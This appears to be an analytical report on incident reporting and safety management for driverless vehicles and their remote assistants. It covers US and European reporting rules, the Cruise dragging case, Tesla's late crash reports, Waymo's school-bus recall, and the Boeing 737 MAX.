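In an invented example, a driverless taxi stops at a junction where a temporary sign bans left turns during roadworks. Its software sends a proposed left turn to a remote assistant for confirmation. The assistant overlooks the sign and approves the turn. The taxi turns, an oncoming driver brakes hard and stops just short of it, and both vehicles carry on. The turn is illegal, but nobody is hurt, nothing is damaged, and every part of the taxi has worked as designed, including its request for confirmation.

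The table applies the schemes already in law to this event.

| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover the left turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order | A crash with the automation engaged at some point from 30 seconds before it | 5 calendar days if serious, otherwise the 15th of the next month | NHTSA | No |
| California's monthly reports | Certain system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking | Monthly | California DMV | No |
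| California's noncompliance notice | A police officer alleges a traffic violation | 72 hours for the company to respond | The manufacturer | Only if an officer issues a notice |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles, as adopted in 2022 | A safety-relevant occurrence, with or without harm | At once, within a month or yearly, depending on the type | Vehicle-approval authorities, among others | Probably, in the yearly report |
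| EU AI Act | Death or another serious harm listed in the Act | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Market surveillance authority | No |
| EU aviation law | An occurrence that may pose a significant risk to safety | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 for the organisation | National aviation authority | Yes, if a controller made a similar mistake |

### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since 16 June 2025 and applies to the companies it names. It defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys. For vehicles with an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. The Santa Monica collision fell under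 this deadline because the car hit a pedestrian.

The taxi's company does not have to report the left turn to NHTSA, because there was no impact. If the oncoming driver had swerved into a lamp post, the company would have had to report a crash, since the definition includes a vehicle that contributes to someone else's impact. Whether the assistant's mistake gets reported therefore depends on whether the other driver avoids a crash.

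For less serious crashes, ADS companies must report monthly if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. They must report crashes with less damage only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or object. Some minor crashes that result from slow remote help can therefore go unreported. For example, if an automated taxi waits two minutes in a lane for an answer and a van bumps into it, causing $600 of damage, the company need not report the crash because the van hit the taxi.

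NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice that kept the order unchanged, explains that the limit was meant to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary one. The agency accepts that automation can contribute to such crashes, but expects minor ones to reveal little about defects. That may be right for defects in the vehicle, but it is less convincing for problems at a remote desk, because the main effect of slow responses there is to leave cars stationary in traffic.

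Even when a company reports a crash, the remote assistant's part may be hard to find. The federal data can identify a remote human. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla crash report formally classified as a remote-operator collision. But an assistant who only approved the car's own plan might not count as the car's operator. The assistant's role would then be explained in the report's free-text narrative, which is one of three fields that a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. The other two are the version of the automation and whether the vehicle was within its permitted operating conditions.

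### A police officer as the trigger

California's monthly reports, which replaced its disengagement reports, also leave out the left turn, because no component failed, the taxi didn't get stuck, and the other car's driver, not the taxi, braked hard.

The state can also learn of it from the police. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law has been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the manufacturer. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. A notice doesn't require a collision or malfunction, so this rule fits the left-turn case better than any other American rule described here. But an officer has to see the violation, so the number of notices will partly reflect where the police spend their time.

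The notice applies only when the vehicle was in autonomous mode, which the California DMV defines as the automated system performing the driving task. The vehicle stays in autonomous mode when an assistant approves a maneuver. If a remote driver had steered the taxi through the same turn, the taxi would not have been in autonomous mode, and the officer would presumably have had to treat the remote driver as an ordinary driver. Two companies could therefore commit the same violations and receive different numbers of notices.

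A notice also records what the taxi did but not why. The DMV would have to ask to find out that a person approved the turn. It can send a *preliminary information notice* and then a fuller *request for information*. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* lets the department suspend a company's permit to deploy vehicles if the company fails to answer a request properly or on time. Routinely asking after every notice whether a remote assistant took part, and what the assistant saw, would take very little effort and would supply much of the missing information.

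### Reportable occurrences in Europe and at the UN

Under the European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles, a remote intervention operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle has proposed. The assistant in the example was therefore allowed to do this job but did it badly. The rules class safety-relevant interaction with a remote operator as a non-critical occurrence, so the left turn counts as one even though nobody was hurt.

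The 2022 text requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of safety-critical occurrences without delay. Manufacturers have a month to report certain occurrences that they need to remedy, and they send the approval authority a broader report every year. The left turn would probably appear in the yearly report, perhaps counted in a total of several hundred cases. That report can show that assistants often miss temporary signs, but it would come too late to protect anyone at that junction because the roadworks would already be gone.

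The rules also distinguish *in-service reporting*, which consists of data from the manufacturer, from *in-service monitoring*, which includes data from other sources. A complaint from the oncoming driver could therefore be part of the monitoring, but the authority would rely on the manufacturer to include it in the report.

UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, would create a similar duty for countries that apply it. A turn that caused no harm seems unlikely to meet the thresholds for a critical occurrence in the guidance on applying the regulation, so whether it became visible would depend on how manufacturers report lesser events. Some of the reporting rules are still unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in autumn 2026 the United Kingdom asked what to report after a vehicle has reached a *mitigated risk condition*, the UN texts' counterpart to the minimal risk condition. Reports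 from after that point would matter for remote assistance, since assistants often begin work when a car has stopped. GlobalAutoRegs also lists amendments on monitoring and reporting that the European Commission proposed that autumn.

The EU AI Act sets a much higher threshold. A *serious incident* is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report it within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted.

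This duty would not cover the taxi, because most of the Act's direct duties do not apply to AI in approved vehicles. It will apply to traffic-control software from December 2027. If that software proposed an unsafe signal plan, an operator approved it and two buses narrowly missed each other, there would still be no serious incident to report.

EU aviation law comes closest to covering the assistant's mistake itself. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others to report occurrences that may represent a significant risk to safety. For aircraft operators, the list of reportable occurrences includes an unsafe clearance from air traffic control, even if no harm results. The organisation must then analyse the occurrence. If it finds a real or potential risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and, in principle,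 final results within three months. NHTSA's order requires basic facts about a crash, and the causes are examined in a later investigation.

### What Cruise left out

A clear reporting trigger and a short deadline don't guarantee a useful report. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. According to the California DMV's suspension order, it moved about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before stopping again.

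Cruise had video of both movements. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw at that meeting ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the longer footage on 13 October.

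Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Staff had then let the video "speak for itself" instead of describing the dragging aloud. This is a more innocent explanation than a deliberately shortened video, but a bad connection can't explain why Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

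The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to three payments:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services;
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, under a consent order that also required a plan to improve its reporting;
- a criminal fine of $500,000, under a deferred prosecution agreement in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

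Cruise's payments came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits did the company far more damage, because it could no longer run driverless cars in California.

The crash trigger had worked, since Cruise knew it had to report and did so promptly. But its report left out the most important thing the car did, which was to move again after it first stopped. NHTSA's current order could still allow this omission. When a company learns something new, it must update fields that include the vehicle's movement before the crash, but no field is specifically for movement afterwards. The company would have to describe that in the narrative, part of which it can try to keep confidential. Two compulsory questions would make the omission much harder: did the vehicle move again after it first stopped, and did a person approve the movement?

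The California DMV can still suspend a deployment permit immediately if the manufacturer misrepresents information about the safety of its automated system. It can also act, with 30 days' notice, over incorrect or misleading data reports, including those submitted by a contractor.

Some commenters wanted NHTSA to require independent verification of companies' reports. The agency refused because verification would delay the reports, and it wants to learn of a crash while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news coverage and complaints. NHTSA can use those sources to find crashes that a company failed to report, but they are much less likely to show what happened on a remote assistant's screen. For that, NHTSA would need to request the remote assistance desk's log.

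### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after receiving numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash, and many arrived in a single batch. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

Delays like this can distort monthly crash totals. Suppose a fleet has ten crashes a month but reports only four of each month's crashes on time from January to June, then files the other 36 reports in July. The totals would be low through June and jump in July, even though the crash rate never changed. If a software update in February had caused some of the crashes, NHTSA would have lost five months in which to notice.

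The deadline runs from when a company has *notice* of a crash. NHTSA's order defines notice as information received from any source and in any form, including reports from the vehicle itself, whether or not the company has verified it. This makes it hard for a company to argue that a fault in its data collection kept it from having notice, since even an unread crash signal on its server would seem to count. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, so a single report that was 180 days late could in theory cost about $5 million.

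Besides the reports that arrive late, some never arrive at all, and nobody outside the company can count them. In its statement *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the amended version for not meaningfully addressing underreporting.

### Reporting one's own mistakes

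Suppose the assistant realises an hour later that the left turn was illegal. The sign was at the very edge of the camera image, and other assistants will probably miss it too. Only this assistant knows this, and has little reason to mention it if the result is a lost certification.

The company is unlikely to find the error by itself. In the sample plan for 500 taxis, reviewers check 2,000 of about 237,000 accepted answers a month, so they would have roughly a 1 in 120 chance of picking this one.

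Aviation has dealt with the same problem through confidential reporting. In the United States, pilots, controllers and others can report a mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA is a good host for the scheme because it has no power to take away a pilot's licence, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. If the report was sent within 10 days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a penalty for an inadvertent violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or people with a recent record of violations.

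EU aviation law protects people who file mandatory reports as well as those who file voluntary ones. This protection is based on a principle called *just culture*, under which an organisation doesn't punish people for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. People lose the protection if they show a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

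Under this principle, an assistant who overlooked a sign at the edge of the picture should keep the job and help the company fix the display. An assistant who approved 40 questions in a row without opening the pictures should not expect the same treatment. The session log can help distinguish these cases because it shows which images were open and for how long. Some cases will be harder, such as an assistant who glanced at the picture for half a second because the company had set a strict speed target. Someone other than the manager who set the target should judge those.

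Waymo's policy of immediately decertifying assistants who make mistakes does not fit this principle very well. Retraining assistants before they handle more questions can be sensible, and they can regain their certification. But if decertification reduces their pay, they have a reason to keep quiet about errors the company hasn't found. Paying assistants in full while they retrain after reporting their own mistakes would remove much of that reason.

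The number of confidential reports is an unreliable measure of how often errors happen. A rise from 10 reports a month to 30 may mean that assistants are making more mistakes or that they have begun to trust the reporting scheme. The Eurocontrol study of collision-avoidance advisories avoided this problem by using radar data. Confidential reports are more useful for understanding why errors happen than for counting them, so they can't replace random review and planted faults.

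#### Assistants who work for contractors

A remote assistant may work for a staffing company, which the robotaxi company can replace. EU aviation law covers this kind of arrangement by protecting "employees and contracted personnel" from both their own employer and the organisation that uses their services, so an airline couldn't avoid the rule by asking a contractor to remove someone who had reported an honest error.

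The American rules described here give remote assistants for road vehicles no equivalent protection. A federal vehicle safety law forbids manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships to retaliate against employees who report defects or breaches of the reporting rules. A staffing company that supplies assistants may not be any of these, so the law may not cover its staff. A separate provision offers rewards to whistleblowers, including contractors, but a reward years later is little help to someone who has just lost their shifts. Staff overseas may find even the existing protection hard to use.

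These laws also don't fit the case of the assistant at the junction, who wants to report their own error, because they help workers who expose something the company did wrong. The EU's general whistleblower law has the same limitation, although it covers transport safety and people who work for contractors.

The California DMV may refuse a manufacturer a deployment permit because of a contractor's act or omission that creates an unreasonable risk. This gives the manufacturer a good reason to supervise its contractor closely, but it could also encourage the manufacturer to have the contractor dismiss anyone who admits a mistake. A rule that holds the company responsible works better alongside one that protects people who report mistakes.

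### The dispute over publishing incident data

NHTSA posts the crash reports online every month, with personal details and confidential business information removed. When it asked for comments in 2026 on continuing the order, companies and safety groups disagreed about how much information the agency should collect.

The companies' first objection is to the work involved. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, questioned NHTSA's estimate of the burden and asked for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA kept both the estimate and the deadline. It expects about 110 companies to file 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking two hours, or about 19,200 hours in total. That averages 175 hours per company, a little over a month's work for one person. This seems a modest amount of work in return for being allowed to run automated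 vehicles on public roads, though a company with many crashes will have much more to do.

The burden argument is stronger against reporting near misses, which NHTSA also declined to require. At the error rates in the sample plan, assistants would let about 486 wrong suggestions through each month, most of which would only put a car in a slightly worse lane. If the company could find them all and each needed a two-hour report, it would spend almost 11,700 hours a year on reports for one fleet of 500 taxis, about 60% of the present national total.

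A summary would cost far less. Each month the company could report how many questions its assistants answered, how many answers it checked, how many of those were wrong and how many could have injured someone. It would file a full report only for the last group. The regulator would have to set the sample size and require random sampling, so that companies couldn't improve their figures by checking only easy questions.

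Some companies object that the published figures are misleading. Marsh (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, argues on behalf of a small company, Robo Shepherd, that "crash" is a loaded term covering many events that manufacturers cannot influence. The objection has some merit, since a driver hitting a properly parked robotaxi is not evidence about the robotaxi's software. The $1,000 limit already excludes many such cases. NHTSA kept the broad definition because a narrower one would require companies to decide which crashes were their fault, and the Cruise case is a good reason not to rely on companies to do that.

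Comparing companies is harder because NHTSA declined to require total mileage. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison, but people will compare the published counts anyway, and without mileage they are more likely to be misled. If one fleet has 40 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 10 in 1 million, the second has a quarter as many crashes on the public list but two and a half times the crash rate. California requires companies to report their miles, which suggests that a national requirement would be feasible.

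Mileage would correct the largest error in comparing the fleets. It wouldn't make them comparable alone, since one may drive at night in a city centre and the other on quiet suburban roads, but researchers could then adjust for the type of road. NHTSA replied that it can obtain mileage when it investigates a company. That meets the agency's needs but doesn't help a city decide whether to worry about a fleet on its streets.

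Confidentiality is a weak reason to hide whether a person approved the movement that led to a crash, though it is a stronger one when the information would reveal how a company's software works. Federal law bars NHTSA from sharing information it holds as confidential, even with state governments, so a state may have to license a fleet without seeing the full account of its crashes. A separate yes-or-no field for remote assistance, which companies could not mark as confidential, would let the public count these cases without learning anything about the software.

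Companies can fairly complain about duplication, since California's reports overlap with the federal ones, as Inside Global Tech notes. NHTSA wants consistent national requirements to replace a patchwork of state rules. A single form would save work, but if the present federal form were used, the public would lose California's data on immobilised vehicles and police notices. NHTSA plans to turn its reporting order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, into a permanent regulation. That would be a good time to add mileage and remote assistance to the national form and drop the state reports it made redundant.

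## How an incident record changes a system in service

To make a vehicle safer after an incident, someone at the company has to find out what went wrong, change the software, the remote desk or the routes, and check whether the change helped. Sending a report to NHTSA or a European authority isn't enough. A safety management system (SMS) organises the investigation, the change and the check as a loop. The table lists typical roles, though job titles differ between companies.

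| Step | Who decides | How the loop can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Duty safety officer | The record goes to a department that pays the fine and files the letter |
| Preserving data | Duty safety officer | The desk's video disappears before anyone asks for it |
| Causal analysis | Investigators outside the software team | They stop at the first plausible cause |
| Updating the list of hazards | Head of safety | The list covers software errors but not wrong answers from the desk |
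| Choosing a fix | Safety committee | Members wait for a perfect fix while the cars keep driving |
| Testing | Test team | The tests repeat only the cases already known |
| Release | Release manager, with a veto for the head of safety | Some cars keep the old version for weeks |
| Checking that it worked | Someone who didn't build the fix | Nobody knows how often the cars have met the hazard since |
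| Revising the safety case | Head of safety, then an outside reviewer | The company closes the file and leaves the old claim standing |

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good case for tracing these steps because NHTSA has published much of the paperwork. An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

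### From a bus camera to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the extended stop arm. A local television station aired video of the incident that month, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an inquiry based on one media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

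In Austin, school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. The cameras filmed Waymo cars doing this 19 times between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The violation notice goes by post to the registered owner, which in these cases is Waymo. A company triaging incidents therefore has to treat a traffic ticket as a safety record as well as a bill.

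Waymo gave its own account in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its monitoring had found a car that, on 22 September, slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the defect, though it is unclear from the filing whether this was the Atlanta car. In October, Waymo's engineers examined a rise in such events and found the cause.

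Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. The fix prioritized staying stopped while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

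On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee chose to release the fix immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled update, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall, which the company filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the new software by then, so the recall led to no further repairs, but it put the cause and the remedy on the public record, where outsiders could test them.

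The defect Waymo gave as the cause may not explain all 19 passings that Austin's cameras recorded. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The other seven passings may have produced no citation, or may have had another cause. Any that happened in August or early September would be hard to blame on a release that most of the cars did not yet have.

NHTSA asked for the evidence that could settle this in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. For each incident it wanted:

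- the software version and the time at which the car requested remote help;
- video from 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it;
- all video of the remote assistant's involvement;
- a reconstruction of the car's planned path and of what it predicted others would do;
- an account of how Waymo first learned of the incident.

It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company could use the same list to order its own staff to preserve records on the day of an incident, while the video still exists.

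The question about how Waymo learned of each incident matters because outsiders detected so many of them. Waymo's monitoring found one early event and the rise in October, but a television station prompted the federal inquiry, and the school district supplied most of the documented cases. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the reports come mainly from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone witnessing an incident. A city with neither cameras nor witnesses would therefore have no reported incidents, even if some had occurred.

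### Whether to keep driving during the repair

In November the school district, Austin ISD, wrote to Waymo that Waymo's cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. Five had happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to assure it that software updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were being picked up and dropped off.

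On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had suspended service or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed a recall but refused to suspend service because it considered the fix sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin could not overrule Waymo because city officials are forbidden to regulate autonomous vehicles (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

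The cars involved in the five November violations may still have had the old software, because all five happened by 14 November and Waymo was installing the update until the 17th. This makes the violations weaker evidence against the fix. If the cars did have the old software, the fix hadn't failed, but Waymo had told the district too early that it was in place. Checking each car's software version would settle this. If updated cars accounted for half the encounters with buses in those days, and the update made no difference, the chance of all five violations coming from cars without it would be 1 in 32.

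Waymo had an argument for continuing to operate at school times. It told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human benchmarks (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). If its passengers had switched to ordinary cars at those times, children might have been in more danger overall. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of stop-arm violations.

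That last figure is weak evidence, because human drivers vastly outnumber robotaxis. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people at obeying school bus laws. A proper comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses, so NHTSA's request for the number of encounters was very useful. The cars could be much safer than people around pedestrians in general and still be worse around school buses.

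Waymo reacted faster to a different hazard the following spring. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. In response to that single event, Waymo barred its cars the same day from driving in places and weather with a higher risk of such floods, although it had no final fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

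Waymo had choices between full service and none, even though school buses are harder to avoid than floods because they are on ordinary streets twice a day. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using apps that track school buses. Waymo seems to have had little reason to reject every temporary measure, at least until every car had the update and a few weeks of bus-camera footage had come in.

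### The wrong answer on 12 January

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car travelling east on East Oltorf Street in Austin met a westbound school bus that was loading children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and, after a fourth vehicle passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed.

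Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing traffic prompted the car's query. The NTSB's account gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, human drivers who broke the law may have contributed to the car's uncertainty.

The November software fix was for cars that decided by themselves to move out of a bus's way. This car had stayed where it was and asked for help, so the fix may have worked as intended. The assistant who answered wrongly cleared the car to pass the bus. A count of "school buses passed" would not distinguish between these two kinds of failure, so the list of hazards needs a separate entry for mistaken clearance by an assistant, with its own causes and fixes.

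One possible cause is the wording of the question, which asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could answer either part. It would be clearer to ask "Is any red light flashing, or is a stop arm out?" and to keep the car stopped unless the assistant rules out both. Poor video could also be a cause. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a few frames might show a bus with its lights apparently off. Waymo has been working with the school district to record different light patterns, which might help the assistants as well as the software.

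The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence. The lack of one seems a less likely explanation, since the Waymo staff without US licences work overseas and this assistant was in Michigan. Fatigue, hurry and poor training are also possible, and the session log should help to distinguish between them.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the incident, although School Bus Fleet reported in its headline that the agency had attributed it to human error. Even if the NTSB finds that the assistant misread the scene, the analysis shouldn't end there, because retraining that person would leave the next assistant with the same ambiguous question and poor picture.

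### Can the car reject bad advice?

All seven companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant. His office cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt those assurances.

Zoox promised that its robotaxi would refuse any guidance that was dangerous or didn't match the actual scene, even if the assistant had been working from old images. One case of a Zoox vehicle following such guidance would disprove that. Waymo wrote that its system "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". The January incident doesn't contradict this statement, and hardly any incident could, because Waymo claimed only that the car is able to refuse.

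Waymo's assurance is most believable when the car has better information than the assistant, as in the company's video of a car waiting for a cyclist. In Austin, the car asked a person for a fact, and it would have had little need to ask if it could reliably tell that the answer "No" was wrong. The protection is therefore weakest for questions where the car most depends on a human.

A second check should make the outcome safer when the software and the assistant disagree. Waymo could reply that its cars use the assistant this way, asking even when they are fairly confident. In that case, if the software thought the signals were probably active and the assistant said they were not, the car should have stayed put or asked someone else. If the software had no view, the assistant was the only safeguard against passing the bus illegally. The car could still have braked for a child it detected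 in its path, which is a valuable but separate protection.

A company can measure how often the car rejects assistants' wrong answers by replaying recorded scenes in simulation and feeding the software deliberately wrong answers. It should report the results separately for each type of question, since an excellent result on questions about cyclists could hide a poor one on bus signals. Suppose a safety case assumes that assistants answer 1 in 100 questions about school buses wrongly and that the car rejects 90% of those answers. A wrong answer would then take effect on 1 in 1,000 questions. If the car in fact rejects none of them, the rate is 1 in 100, ten times what the safety case assumes.

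The wording of the safety case has to change as well. The claim that "the car remains stopped for a loading school bus" should be split into two, one that the software doesn't move the car off by itself and one that staff at the desk don't wrongly release the car. Each claim then needs its own indicator. Waymo's public statements about the January incident don't address this. The company said it appreciated the NTSB's work and would collaborate with the investigation.

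### Where the investigations stand

When the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation. Koopman expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028. As of early December 2026, the NTSB has published only preliminary facts, without a probable cause or recommendations.

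On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It can lead to a new or wider recall, but it isn't a finding that the remedy failed. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

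Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the reply and notes that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its summary.

"Most" is difficult to interpret without that total. Suppose there were 20 illegal passings in the 12 weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 weeks after it. Then 60% came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 1.7 to 1. The fix would have helped without solving the problem.

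Austin's figures suggest an improvement. The district's count rose by four between mid-November and 23 January, which included roughly seven weeks of school. The earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have added 10 or 11. If the cars met as many buses as before, chance alone would produce four or fewer only about 2% of the time. At least one of the four, on 12 January, involved a wrong answer from the remote desk.

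The absence of citations since March is also encouraging. With none in roughly 20 school weeks, the true rate is probably below 0.15 a week by the rule of three, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. But violations lead to citations only when cameras or witnesses catch them. Waymo may also have changed its routes or hours, which would protect children just as well but would make the drop in citations weaker evidence about the software or the assistants.

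### Showing that a fix worked

These arguments would be much shorter if the company had published a prediction before releasing the fix. "Material improvement", the phrase Waymo used in Austin, could describe almost any result except a rise. A prediction should include the rate the company expects, the date by which it will know the result, and what it will do if the prediction is wrong.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet illegally passes 2 in every 1,000 stopped school buses, and its engineers predict that an update will cut this to 0.2. After 1,500 encounters without a violation, the company could be fairly confident that the rate had fallen below 2 per 1,000. It would need about 15,000 such encounters to be equally confident that the rate was below 0.2. A fleet that meets 500 stopped buses a day would reach 15,000 in 30 school days, but one that meets 50 would need 300, which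 is more than a school year. A small fleet can therefore show fairly soon that a fix helped, but should wait much longer before announcing that the problem is solved.

Before release, engineers can replay old incidents with the new software. Waymo reported "successful validation" of its fix in its filing but did not describe the tests. Keeping some incidents hidden from the engineers until the end is good practice, because a fix may otherwise work only for the cases they studied.

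Incidents in freeway construction zones led Waymo to restrict where its cars drive and to update their software. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its response to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane. The committee restricted freeway driving again, and Waymo updated the software in June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the company recalled 4,488 vehicles in November after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. For now the cars are staying off freeways, which prevents further entries while Waymo looks for a better remedy.

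A fix can also create new errors. A car that waits longer for school buses may sit behind a parked bus with its lights off, or delay a fire engine that the old software would have let through. It may also request remote assistance more often. The June freeway remedy included more remote assistance for cars that had entered a construction zone, which added work for the assistance desk. After a software release, the company should therefore monitor waiting times and wrong answers at the desk, as well as how the cars drive.

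### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX, a case from conventional automation, shows the risk of relying on people as a temporary safeguard while engineers prepare a fix. MCAS, the software that could push the aircraft's nose down, relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and respond to a wrong activation within about four seconds. The US House transport committee's 2020 report revealed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

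The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had also been too easy. Boeing had made MCAS move the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that would trigger it. In a real failure, a shaking control column and conflicting speed and height readings also distracted the pilots.

On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, another crew flying the same Lion Air 737 MAX encountered the fault. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Their log entry mentioned neither the shaking control column nor the switches they had used. Indonesia's investigators concluded that the maintenance staff and the next crew therefore lacked information they needed. All 189 people on board died in the crash the next morning.

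The crash showed that a single bad sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and that a crew could fail to stop it. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. In December it estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a design change. The aircraft kept flying because the agency considered the instructions enough protection for the months Boeing needed to rewrite the software.

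The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. Changing only that figure to 90 in 100 would have raised the estimate to about 150 crashes. The estimate used to justify continued flying therefore depended heavily on a response rate that nobody had measured under realistic conditions. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had cut the power to the stabiliser, as the instructions required, but could not turn it by hand at the speed they were flying, and they later switched the power back on.

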